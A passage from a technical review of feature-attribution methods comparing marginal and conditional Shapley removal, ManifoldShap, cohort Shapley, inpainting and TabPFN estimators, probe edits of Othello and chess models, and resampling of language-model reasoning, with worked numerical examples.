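These results are strong evidence that the internal board influences the predicted moves, and that the model applies the rules of Othello to boards it could never have encountered. A hidden pathway is a less likely explanation here than in Liu and Chen's experiments, where the search rewarded edits for producing a particular answer. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations to change the probe's reading, without regard to the predicted moves. An accidental pathway would also be unlikely to produce a complete list of legal moves for board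 after board.

Editing the internal board can succeed even where the model may have another way of finding legal moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that late in the game the model often reaches the right moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. It may be using a simpler method when few squares are empty. Even at that stage, editing the internal board changed the predictions correctly, with an average error of 0.11.

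The experiment also had two advantages that most applications lack. The rules of Othello determine which moves are legal on any arrangement of discs, so the researchers had a correct answer to compare with, whereas no rule gives the right credit decision for a person who cannot exist. The training games were random, so they covered a much wider range of boards than games between people trying to win.

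Karvonen's chess model, trained on human games, did less well on a similar test. He deleted a piece from its internal board and checked whether its next moves were legal on a board without that piece. The edit raised the share of legal moves from 41% to 92%, still below the model's usual 99.9%. In one example, deleting a pawn also made the other pawns less distinct in the internal board, so the edit changed more than the intended piece.

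Both tests measure only whether moves are legal, but removal scores in chess depend on how highly the model rates a position or move. On the boards with up to 15 knights, Mészáros and colleagues' network still made mostly legal moves even when it chose among them almost at random.

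## What it should mean for a feature to be missing

Marginal removal fills in a missing feature without regard to the features that were kept, while conditional removal uses only values that fit them. The dispute over which to use matters when features depend on each other, because the two methods can then give very different scores.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing two similar-sounding questions: how the model uses a feature, and what we can infer about the model's output from that feature. The vocabulary adds to the confusion. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that marginal Shapley values are also called "interventional" and conditional ones "observational".

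### Two features that are always equal

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example that shows the difference. Two yes/no features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, always have the same value, so the inputs (1,0) and (0,1) never occur. The inputs (0,0) and (1,1) are equally likely. The model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. The prediction to explain is the model's output of 1 for the input (1,1).

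| Features kept | $v(S)$, marginal removal | $v(S)$, conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules give different outputs only when $x_2$ stays and $x_1$ is missing. Marginal removal draws $x_1$ from the data independently of $x_2$, so $x_1$ is 0 half the time and the average output is 0.5. Under conditional removal, $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, so the output is always 1.

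Each feature arrives first in half of the orders. The marginal scores are therefore

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0$$

and the conditional scores are

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.25$$

The marginal scores correctly show that the model uses only $x_1$, but computing them requires running the model on the impossible inputs (1,0) and (0,1). Conditional removal uses only possible inputs, but gives half the credit to a feature the model doesn't use.

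Many other models produce the same outputs on the two possible inputs. Here are the scores for some of them:

| Model | Marginal scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ | Conditional scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $x_2$ | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $11x_1 - 10x_2$ | 5.5, −5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Conditional scores are the same for both models. This is a serious problem for an engineer if the two features come from separate sensors. If the second sensor fails and reports 0, the model $x_1$ will still output 1, while the model $11x_1 - 10x_2$ will output 11. But someone who uses the models only on possible inputs would find scores of 5.5 and −5 baffling.

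### Changing the inputs of a program

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal removal by separating the features of a real object from the numbers that a program receives. A loan applicant has an actual age, and the lender's program receives a number for age. The two normally match, but anyone can type in a different number. Doing so is an intervention, which means setting a value regardless of what would usually determine it.

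In the notation of causal research, $do(X_S = x_S)$ means that someone sets the features in $S$ to the values $x_S$, as opposed to observing that they have those values. If $Y$ is the program's output, then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

The right-hand side is the value function for marginal removal. The formula holds however age, income and employment affect one another in the outside world, because it describes only how the model's inputs affect its output. It does not describe what would happen if the applicant's real circumstances changed.

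The conditional average can mislead someone who wants to know this effect. In the two-feature example, observing that $x_2$ is 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, but the whole increase comes from $x_1$, which we now know is 1 as well.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that the shortcut Lundberg and Lee took to compute SHAP gives the correct value function, and that attempts to improve SHAP with better conditional averages make it worse.

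On this view, impossible inputs are not a problem in themselves, because the output of 11 for (1,0) is a fact about the program. But a neural network's output for an impossible input may be an accident of training.

### Staying on the data

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) want $v(S)$ to resemble the model's prediction when we know only the features in $S$. The conditional average is the natural choice because it estimates that prediction with the smallest expected squared error. Marginal removal ignores what the known features tell us about the missing ones.

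The choice of removal method can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues trained a model to predict mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, then added up the scores within twelve groups of related features. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk most under their version of conditional removal and lowered it most under ordinary Kernel SHAP. They trust the conditional result more, based on simulations.

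Simulations of this kind cannot settle the dispute, however, because each side measured errors against its own definition, which should be expected to favor its own approach. Aas and colleagues took the exact conditional Shapley values as the truth. In one simulation with ten features, Kernel SHAP missed them by 1.18 on average and the best of their own methods by 0.20. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took the truth to be each coefficient times the feature's difference from its average, which is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. In their tests, marginal removal came closer.

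Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, ran a fairer test. They generated data with 20 features, each equal to 0 or 1 plus some noise. In 99% of the rows, all the features had the same value before the noise was added. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features had the opposite value from the other fifteen. A model learned to detect the outliers with 100% accuracy. Anyone who knew how the data were made would attribute an outlier to its first five features, so the researchers counted an explanation as wrong unless those five had the highest scores.

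Marginal removal gave a wrong explanation about a quarter of the time with very little noise, and about two thirds of the time with the most noise. Conditional removal was wrong far less often. Marginal removal does worse because it mixes values from different rows. Combining a row of values near 0 with a row of values near 1 creates a new outlier, so the method compares the outlier being explained with other outliers it has created.

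The model seems to behave sensibly here, since the mixed rows are unlike the data, although Frye and colleagues present this as a case of uncontrolled behaviour on unrealistic inputs. The fault lies in the comparison, because someone who asks why a transaction looks suspicious wants to compare it with normal transactions, and marginal removal supplies few of them.

### The conditions that conditional scores break

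Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that Shapley's four conditions apply to the value function $v$, whereas users care about the model $f$. Under conditional removal, $v$ depends on the data as well as the model, so a property of the model may not carry over to the attribution scores.

Conditional removal fails most clearly on a condition called Dummy, which requires a score of zero for any feature the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional removal gave all ten nonzero scores.

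Under another condition, Demand Monotonicity, if raising a feature never lowers the model's output, then raising it should never lower its score. In their example, the model is $100x + y$ and the possible inputs are (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1), all equally likely. The conditional score of $y$ is about 16.1 for the input (1,0) and about −7.9 for (1,1), so the score falls even though both $y$ and the output rise.

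These numbers make sense as a measure of what we learn about the output from knowing $y$, though they look absurd as an account of what the model does with $y$. When $y$ is 0, $x$ must be 1, so learning that $y$ is 0 is good evidence of a high output. When $y$ is 1, $x$ may be 0, so learning that $y$ is 1 lowers the expected output from about 67 to 51.

Sundararajan and Najmi also argue that conditional scores break Linearity, which requires the scores for a sum of two models to equal the sums of their separate scores. Their example doesn't establish this, because they score each model using only the one feature it depends on, but score the sum using both features. If we use both features throughout, the scores add up.

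The example does show that conditional scores depend on which features the analyst includes. If ten features always had the same value and the model used only one of them, conditional removal would give each a score of 0.05, compared with 0.25 when there were two. Marginal removal would give the feature the model uses a score of 0.5, however many copies there were.

The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on American health survey data to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the list of features to be scored, conditional removal gave it some importance and reduced the importance of the other four, even though the model had not changed and never used body mass index.

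Some supporters of conditional removal don't consider it a flaw that a feature with no influence on the prediction can get a nonzero score. Frye and colleagues answer that their scores measure a model's dependence on the information in each feature, not on the feature's place in a formula. Aas and colleagues write that a nonzero score for such a feature would be "very odd", yet the rule they recommend produces these scores.

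### Letting the purpose decide

Chen and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on the purpose of the explanation. They recommend marginal removal, which is "true to the model", for understanding a particular model, and conditional removal, which is "true to the data", for scientists who use a model to learn about the world.

Their example of the first purpose is a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score, then set them to their average values one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

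The model was linear in the log odds of default, so this result follows from arithmetic. Setting a feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly the feature's marginal score, so no other ranking could have done better. The experiment still illustrates that crediting a feature the model ignores is useless to someone who wants to change the model's output by changing its inputs.

For the second purpose, they used the measured activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those genes, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a lasso regression, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero. When several genes carry similar information, the lasso may keep one and drop the rest, so a gene that matters can get a coefficient of zero. Conditional removal gives such genes some credit, and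 they found more of the 40 with its ranking than with the marginal ranking.

A biologist looking for genes to test would therefore prefer the conditional scores from this model. But Chen and colleagues found the genes about as well by applying marginal removal to an elastic net, a linear model that tends to share weight among correlated features. Training the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

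How much conditional scores reveal about the world also depends on the quality of the model. Frye and colleagues show that if the model's predictions match the true probabilities, the conditional value function becomes

$$v(S) = p(y \mid x_S)$$

which is the true probability of the outcome $y$ given the known features. The scores then measure how well each feature predicts the outcome itself. They checked this on survey data about drug use, where a model predicted from ten yes/no answers whether people had taken LSD. The conditional scores closely matched the gains in accuracy that the researchers found by training a separate model for each of the 1,024 sets of features. For a poor model, conditional scores still describe what each feature tells us about the model's output, but that may differ from what it tells us about the outcome.

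### When an ignored feature should get credit

A lender may leave race out of its model and still treat racial groups differently, because other features can act as proxies for it. Suppose a town is completely segregated and the model uses only the applicant's neighbourhood. This is the two-feature example again, with neighbourhood as $x_1$ and race as $x_2$. Marginal removal gives race a score of 0, and conditional removal gives it 0.25. An auditor who wants to know whether the lender's decisions follow racial lines needs the conditional score.

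Frye and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a neural network trained on American census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further, penalizing it whenever switching the entry for sex changed its output. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for more than 98.5% of people. Averaged over the dataset, the marginal score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores of the two networks were similar.

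Both sets of scores are correct. Changing only the entry for sex no longer affects the output, but men and women still get almost exactly the same predictions as before. A company that reported only the marginal score could seem to have removed a bias that was still there.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Sundararajan and Najmi describe an analyst who must check that a model does not use a certain feature. The model does not use it, but conditional removal gives the feature a substantial score, so the analyst wrongly concludes that the model is sensitive to it. If a rule forbids race as an input, marginal removal is a better check than conditional removal, and reading the list of inputs is better than either.

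A conditional score for race is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model uses a proxy for race. Race would get some credit if it were correlated with any feature the model uses, including one a lender has good reason to consider, such as existing debt. A low score doesn't rule out a proxy either, since several correlated features may share the credit. Conditional removal also requires data that record race alongside the other features, which a lender may not have. With such data, an auditor can compare decisions between groups directly or, as Chen and colleagues mention, look for proxies by checking which features are correlated with the sensitive feature.

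### How researchers describe the choice in 2026

Recent work tends to present the rules as suited to different questions. In their survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey recommend marginal removal for debugging and for finding out how a model works, and conditional removal for measuring how well features predict the output in real data. They also agree with Sundararajan and Najmi that every paper should name the version of the Shapley value it uses. Their own survey shows why this matters, because it calls Frye and colleagues' values interventional, although Frye and colleagues define them by the conditional rule. Some researchers try to report both kinds of information together, as in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023).

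In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (September 2026), Gnasso develops a statistical method for conditional scores but does not claim that they are always the right ones. He writes that the choice between conditional and marginal removal "is not a settled matter" and that the two estimate different quantities. In his view, unrealistic inputs are a real drawback when the question is which features carry information about the prediction, but marginal removal has a sound causal meaning when the question is about intervening on the inputs.

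Software still needs a default. Gnasso notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, use marginal removal. Users who don't change the setting therefore get scores for how the model uses its inputs, even if they wanted to know what information the features carry about the output.

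## Restricting perturbations to possible inputs

A removal method can avoid impossible inputs by replacing removed features with realistic values, discarding unrealistic inputs, using only observed cases, or following the rules of the domain. A developer can also train the model to accept inputs with parts missing. Each remedy has drawbacks, and all of them share a limit that better techniques cannot remove.

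In the example of two yes/no features that always have the same value, the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ give the same outputs on both possible inputs. A method that uses only a model's outputs on possible inputs must therefore give both models the same scores. For the input (1,1), Shapley scores must also add up to 0.5, the difference between the output and the average output. If the method gave zero to every feature a model ignores, the second feature would score 0 for both models because the model $x_1$ ignores it, and the first would score 0 for both because the model $x_2$ ignores it. The scores would then add up to 0 instead of 0.5.

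A method restricted to possible inputs therefore has to give some credit to ignored features or give up the fixed total.

### Filling holes in photographs

An inpainter is a generative model that fills a hole in a photograph with content that suits the surroundings. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) added an inpainter to each of three existing methods: occlusion with a grey patch, LIME, and a search for the smallest region that hides the object when blurred. They changed only how the removed regions were filled, and tested the methods on 4,000 photographs that the classifiers labelled correctly.

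Inpainting had smaller side effects than filling with grey. A grey patch entirely outside the box around the object changed the probability of the correct class by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for an inpainted patch. About a fifth of the classifier's predictions on LIME's greyed-out images were "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom). With inpainting, the predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes.

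The explanations improved less. One test draws a box around the highest-scoring region and counts how often the box misses the object:

| Method | Usual filling | Inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 41.9% | 39.0% |
| LIME | 28.1% | 26.6% |
| Smallest blurred region | 24.4% | 24.0% |

Inpainting only made occlusion as accurate as drawing the box around the whole photograph, which ignores the classifier and misses about 39% of the time. A second test blanks out the highest-scoring pixels and measures how fast the classifier's confidence falls. Inpainting improved the results of all three methods on this test, but the test itself runs the classifier on unrealistic images.

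With inpainting, LIME's maps were also usually more stable across random seeds, although ordinary LIME was more stable on pictures of birds and medium-sized objects.

The inpainting model took 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor. Occlusion placed its patch in 4,356 positions, so inpainting alone would take almost 15 minutes per photograph.

The inpainter also failed when Agarwal and Nguyen kept a bird and removed the background. It put feathers and beaks into the background because its training had not included such large gaps around an object. Shapley values require filling such gaps, because the formula gives coalitions of every size the same total weight. Much of each score therefore comes from images in which the inpainter has filled in most of the picture.

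An inpainter can also fill a hole too accurately. If the surroundings reveal what was removed, the inpainter restores it and the output barely changes, so the removed part scores close to zero even if the classifier relied on it. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2021) addresses this with knockoffs, a type of replacement value from statistics. Knockoffs resemble the originals as little as possible while still fitting the data. By definition, swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of originals and knockoffs unchanged, so an input that mixes original values with perfect knockoffs follows the same distribution as real data.

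Popescu and colleagues tested the idea only on small images of handwritten digits. The results depended on the generative model that produced the knockoffs. One version overfitted and poorly balanced making the images realistic with making them different from the original.

Even perfect knockoffs cannot separate features that are completely redundant. If two features always have the same value, a knockoff of the first must equal the second, or the mixed input would be impossible. The knockoff is then an exact copy of the original, so swapping it in does not change the input.

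### Estimating conditional averages in tables

For tabular data, filling in removed features realistically means using conditional removal. The analyst has to estimate the model's average output for every coalition of features, which comes to more than 16,000 averages for a model with 14 features.

One approach draws the missing values from an estimated distribution. If the estimate is poor, some of the completed rows will be unrealistic too.

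Another approach uses regression and needs no invented rows. The conditional average is the number $c$ that best predicts the model's output from the kept values, as measured by squared error:

$$v(S) = \arg\min_{c}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - c)^2 \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

An analyst can run the original model on real rows and train a second model to predict its outputs from only the features in a coalition $S$. Training a separate model for each coalition is usually the most accurate option, but training thousands of them can take weeks.

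In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) avoid this training by using TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a table of examples and a set of new rows, and predicts the outcomes for the new rows without further training. For each coalition, the analyst gives it different columns.

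The February 2026 paper compares TabPFN with older methods on five datasets. The error in the table below is the average squared difference between the original model's output and the estimated $v(S)$, so lower is better. The fifth dataset is the abalone data with one fewer feature, and it gave similar results.

| Dataset | Features | TabPFN, best version | Best older method | Marginal removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
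| Abalone | 8 | 1.142 | 1.180 | 9.144 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.125 | 0.126 | 0.196 |
| Wine | 11 | 0.129 | 0.071 | 0.145 |
| Adult (census) | 14 | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.041 |

On the abalone data, TabPFN reduced computing time from about 12 hours to 4 minutes, though it ran on a GPU and the older method ran on a CPU. On the census data, it took about three days, compared with 35 days for the most accurate method. But on the diabetes data, fitting a plain linear regression for each coalition gave an error of 0.126 in two seconds, while TabPFN took over 12 minutes to reach 0.125.

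On the wine data, TabPFN's best error was about 80% higher than a random forest's, though Olsen and Christensen describe it in their summary as slightly worse than methods built from decision trees. Four of the six TabPFN versions did little or no better than marginal removal. The model being explained was a random forest, whose outputs change in jumps, and TabPFN does better on smooth models. An analyst should therefore choose an estimator that resembles the model being explained.

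### Discarding unrealistic inputs

Marginal removal can also be restricted directly. ManifoldShap, the method that Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose, creates the same perturbed inputs as marginal removal and discards those outside a chosen region $Z$ of realistic inputs. In the simplest case its value function is

$$v(S) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\, g(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[g(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]}$$

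where $g$ is 1 for an input inside $Z$ and 0 for an input outside it. The numerator adds up the outputs that remain, and the denominator corrects for how many there are. In practice, $g$ is a classifier that separates real inputs from altered ones.

Changing the model outside $Z$ cannot affect $v(S)$. If two models' outputs differ by at most $\delta$ on $Z$, their values of $v(S)$ also differ by at most $\delta$.

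In the example where the two features are always equal, ManifoldShap gives the same result as conditional removal. When only $x_2 = 1$ is kept, marginal removal creates the inputs (0,1) and (1,1), and ManifoldShap discards (0,1) because it is impossible. The model, which returns $x_1$, outputs 1 for the remaining input, so both features score 0.25. Taufiq and colleagues prove that a feature the model ignores scores zero if the region of allowed inputs is a box. In a box, every allowed value of one feature can occur with every allowed combination of the others, which is rarely true of real data with dependent features.

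The user also has to choose the size of the region, for example by including every input whose probability density is above a threshold. Raising the threshold excludes more unusual inputs, which better protects the scores from strange outputs but leaves fewer perturbed inputs to average. Lowering it brings the scores closer to those from marginal removal.

To test ManifoldShap, Taufiq and colleagues used two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that outputs $x_1$. They then added $5x_2$ to the output outside a region that holds 99.9% of the data. Marginal removal ranked $x_2$ above $x_1$ in none of 500 cases before the change and in more than half of them afterwards. For ManifoldShap, the share rose from 4% to about 10%. In theory it should not have changed, so the rise probably comes from errors in estimating the region or the averages. Conditional removal ranked $x_2$ above $x_1$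 in more than 30% of cases even before the change.

They also built a deliberately deceptive classifier using data on 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. It judged realistic inputs only by race and all other inputs by two unrelated columns. Marginal removal ranked an unrelated column first more often than race. ManifoldShap never ranked an unrelated column first, and it ranked race first for most defendants. The test favoured ManifoldShap, however, because the method used the same boundary between realistic and other inputs as the classifier did. An auditor would have to guess where a dishonest developer had drawn that boundary.

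### Weighting outputs by their probability

Joint baseline Shapley uses baseline removal, with a reference input $b$, but multiplies the model's output by the probability density $p$ of each perturbed input:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, b_{\bar S})$$

In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) prove that this is the only value function that satisfies a list of conditions they consider desirable. One condition limits the influence of unlikely inputs. If the difference between two models' outputs, multiplied by the density, is never more than $\epsilon$, their values of $v(S)$ can differ by at most a fixed multiple of $\epsilon$.

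In their main test, they trained a network to predict income from census data and made it depend on sex. They then retrained it to reverse the effect of sex on unrealistic inputs, while more than 99% of its predictions on test data stayed the same. The baseline and marginal scores for sex fell sharply and became negative. The conditional scores fell by more than half, and the joint baseline score fell only slightly.

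The method is also quick to set up. On a set of photographs, training a classifier to estimate the density took 74 seconds, while training a second model to estimate conditional averages took 2,976 seconds. Calculating the scores then took about half an hour per image with either method.

As Taufiq and colleagues point out, the method's weakness is that it explains $f$ multiplied by $p$. An impossible input has probability zero, so this product is always 0, which acts as a default value like the 0.5 in Spinnato's chess program.

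The seven possible combinations of three yes/no features show the effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 for every input. The target is (0,0,0) and the reference is (1,1,1). Each possible combination has a probability of 1/7, so $v(S)$ is 1/7 for every coalition except one. Keeping only $x_3$ produces the impossible input (1,1,0), whose value is 0. The scores are therefore

$$\phi_3 = \frac{1}{3}\left(0 - \frac{1}{7}\right) = -\frac{1}{21}, \qquad \phi_1 = \phi_2 = \frac{1}{6}\left(\frac{1}{7} - 0\right) = \frac{1}{42}$$

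The model ignores all its inputs, yet every feature gets a nonzero score. The method does give the right answer for the model that outputs 1 only on the impossible input (1,1,0), because it gives that output no weight, so all the scores are 0.

Yeh and colleagues' results on photographs fit this criticism. They blanked out the highest-scoring pixels and measured the area under the resulting output curve, where a smaller area is better. For output multiplied by density, joint baseline Shapley had the smallest area, 0.207, compared with 0.27 for ordinary baseline removal. But for the model's output alone, baseline removal had a smaller area than joint baseline Shapley, 0.504 compared with 0.549.

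### Using only observed cases

Cohort Shapley, the measure proposed in *Variable importance without impossible data*, uses only inputs that are already in the dataset. To explain a prediction for one person, it starts with everyone in the dataset and narrows the group to a cohort of people who resemble that person on the features in $S$. The value $v(S)$ is the cohort's average prediction. A feature matters if narrowing the group by that feature changes the average.

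The seven possible combinations are few enough to work through in full. The model is $x_1 - 2x_2$, so it ignores $x_3$, and the target is (0,0,0). "Similar" here means having the same value.

| Features kept | Cohort | Model outputs | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All seven | 0, 0, −2, −2, 1, 1, −1 | −3/7 |
| $x_1$ | 000, 001, 010, 011 | 0, 0, −2, −2 | −1 |
| $x_2$ | 000, 001, 100, 101 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1/2 |
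| $x_3$ | 000, 010, 100 | 0, −2, 1 | −1/3 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 000, 001 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | 000, 010 | 0, −2 | −1 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 000, 100 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| All three | 000 | 0 | 0 |

With the usual Shapley weights for three features, the scores are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\phi_1 &= \tfrac13\left(-1 + \tfrac37\right) + \tfrac16\left(0 - \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac16\left(-1 + \tfrac13\right) + \tfrac13\left(0 - \tfrac12\right) = -\tfrac{139}{252}\\
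\phi_2 &= \tfrac13\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac37\right) + \tfrac16\left(0 + 1\right) + \tfrac16\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac13\right) + \tfrac13\left(0 + 1\right) = \tfrac{239}{252}\\
\phi_3 &= \tfrac13\left(-\tfrac13 + \tfrac37\right) + 0 + 0 + 0 = \tfrac{2}{63}
\end{aligned}$$

The scores add up to 3/7, the difference between the target's output of 0 and the average of −3/7.

The third feature gets credit only when it joins the empty coalition. Learning that $x_3$ is 0 raises the average output from −3/7 to −1/3, because the combination (1,1,0), whose output would be −1, is impossible. If it were possible, both averages would be −1/2 and the third feature would score 0.

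Marginal removal and ManifoldShap give different scores for the same model, data and target. ManifoldShap's region here consists of the seven possible combinations.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal | −0.43 | 0.86 | 0 |
| ManifoldShap | −0.44 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Cohort Shapley | −0.55 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

Only marginal removal gives the ignored feature a score of zero. It runs the model on the impossible input (1,1,0), but this does no harm here because the model is linear. Cohort Shapley gives $x_1$ a larger negative score because $x_1 = 0$ makes $x_2 = 1$ slightly more likely, and $x_2 = 1$ lowers the output. It therefore attributes part of the effect of $x_2$ to $x_1$.

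People rarely match exactly on features such as income or age, so the user has to define similarity, usually by dividing values into ranges. Wide ranges group together people who are not very alike, so the final cohort may contain people with different predictions. The scores then explain the cohort's average prediction instead of the target's own.

Narrow ranges cause the opposite problem. Suppose nobody else in the data shares any of the target's values. As soon as one feature is known, the cohort contains only the target, and $v(S)$ equals the target's prediction. Whichever feature comes first in the order takes the entire gap, so with $d$ features each one scores

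$$\phi_i = \frac{f(x) - \text{average prediction}}{d}$$

and the scores contain no information about which features matter. Yeh and colleagues show that regression estimates of conditional averages can end up with the same problem if a single second model is flexible enough to memorise the data.

Mase, Owen and Seiler accept that the ranges are somewhat arbitrary but consider them more transparent than a second black-box model that estimates which values occur together. Anyone who disputes a score can look up which people were in each cohort.

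Cohort Shapley also works when outsiders cannot run the model, because it needs only a list of cases and predictions. Mase, Owen and Seiler applied it to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using 5,278 of the Florida cases. Although COMPAS does not use race, the race score for the prediction was positive for every Black defendant and negative for every White defendant.

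They then scored the difference between what happened and what COMPAS had predicted. The average race score was 0.054 for White defendants and −0.036 for Black defendants, meaning White defendants reoffended more often than predicted and Black defendants less often. These scores describe an association but don't show how COMPAS produces it, because the tool used information missing from the data. The statisticians also warn that the dataset is probably inadequate for judging COMPAS.

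### Moving a chess piece instead of removing it

When a feature cannot be removed, a programmer can use the rules of the domain to choose a different kind of perturbation. The thesis *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* adapts LIME to move pieces to other squares as well as remove them, so kings, which cannot be removed, can also receive a score. On 102 chess puzzles, the adapted method performed about as well as the best existing methods.

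Unlike removing a piece, moving it produces a score that compares its present square with other squares, so the score depends on which squares the programmer includes. A castled king on g1 may get a very high score when compared with a king in the middle of the board, and a score near zero when compared with a king on h1.

Moving pieces does not solve the problem of pieces that shield a king. In Spinnato's example, White's pawn on f4 blocks a rook's attack on the black king, with White to move. Moving the pawn to another column would leave the black king in check on White's turn, which is illegal. Moving it to f5 or f6 is legal, but it would still block the rook. So no legal placement of the pawn shows what happens without the block.

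Domain rules can also help with tabular data. In the example of the parent with a first-born boy, an analyst can remove both features together and give them a joint score, but then cannot tell how much each contributed.

### Resampling a model's reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. To find out whether a sentence in the reasoning mattered, a researcher can delete or rewrite it and let the model continue. But the edited text may be something the model would never have written, so the continuation may be weak evidence of how the model normally reasons.

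*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) recommends resampling instead. The researcher cuts the text just before the sentence and has the model continue from there many times. Some continuations start with a sentence that means the same as the original, and others start differently. Comparing the final answers of the two groups gives the effect of the sentence, using only reasoning that the model wrote itself.

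Suppose a researcher generates 100 continuations. Sixty start with an equivalent sentence, and 54 of these end in "yes". The other 40 start differently, and 12 of these end in "yes". The sentence raises the chance of "yes" from 30% to 90%. This comparison resembles a randomised experiment, because all the continuations follow the same text and chance determines which sentence comes next.

In tests on decision-making tasks, Macar and colleagues found that hand-written edits had small and unstable effects compared with resampling. A single edit can also fail because the model generates the deleted idea again a few sentences later, so the researchers resample whenever the idea returns.

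Resampling requires many runs for each sentence and a rule for deciding when two sentences have the same meaning. It also works poorly when the model nearly always writes the same thing. If 99 of 100 continuations start with the original idea, the comparison group contains only one continuation.

### Training the model to accept missing parts

If a model has learned to handle incomplete inputs, removing a feature no longer produces an unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues' language models learned to do this from texts with missing words.

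A model that accepts missing values can still need examples with the same values missing to work well. Olsen and Christensen left whole columns blank in TabPFN, which accepts missing values. On the smaller abalone dataset, one version had an error of 6.50, which fell to 1.19 when they added examples with the same columns blank. They suspect that TabPFN's original training contained few tables with entire columns missing.

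If a developer trains a model on incomplete inputs before releasing it, the explanations describe the model that people use. But an auditor who retrains a copy of a lender's model gets explanations of the copy, which may use different features from the original even if the two agree on every complete application.

In the example with two equal features, the original model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. A copy trained on incomplete inputs learns to predict the outcome from whichever feature is present, so it outputs 1 when it receives only $x_2 = 1$. Both features now score 0.25, as under conditional removal. The score for $x_2$ is correct for the copy, which uses $x_2$ when $x_1$ is missing, but not for the original model.

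It is safer for an auditor to leave the original model unchanged and train a second model to predict the original's average output on incomplete inputs. This is the regression approach to conditional removal.

When a program learns which parts of an input to hide, its choice of parts can also carry information. If the program that chooses a learned mask for chess, like Hammersborg and Strümke's, has access to the whole board, its choice can give the network information beyond what is on the visible squares. The mask then doesn't prove which squares matter, even though the network receives only the visible ones.

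*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) warns that a model trained to select features can encode the prediction in its selection. For example, two networks could be trained together on chess positions. The first receives the full board and selects one square to leave visible, and the second predicts who is winning from that masked board. Training could lead the first network to reveal a1 when White is winning and h8 when Black is winning. The second would then be correct every time, even if both squares were empty, and the saliency map would highlight a corner of the board that has nothing to do with the position.

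As a remedy, Jethani and colleagues propose training the predicting network separately, on random masks. The position of a random mask contains no information about the answer, so the network has to learn from what is visible. A program that later chooses masks for this network cannot improve the predictions by encoding the answer in the masks' positions, because the network was never trained to decode it.

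## Checking the perturbations and the scores

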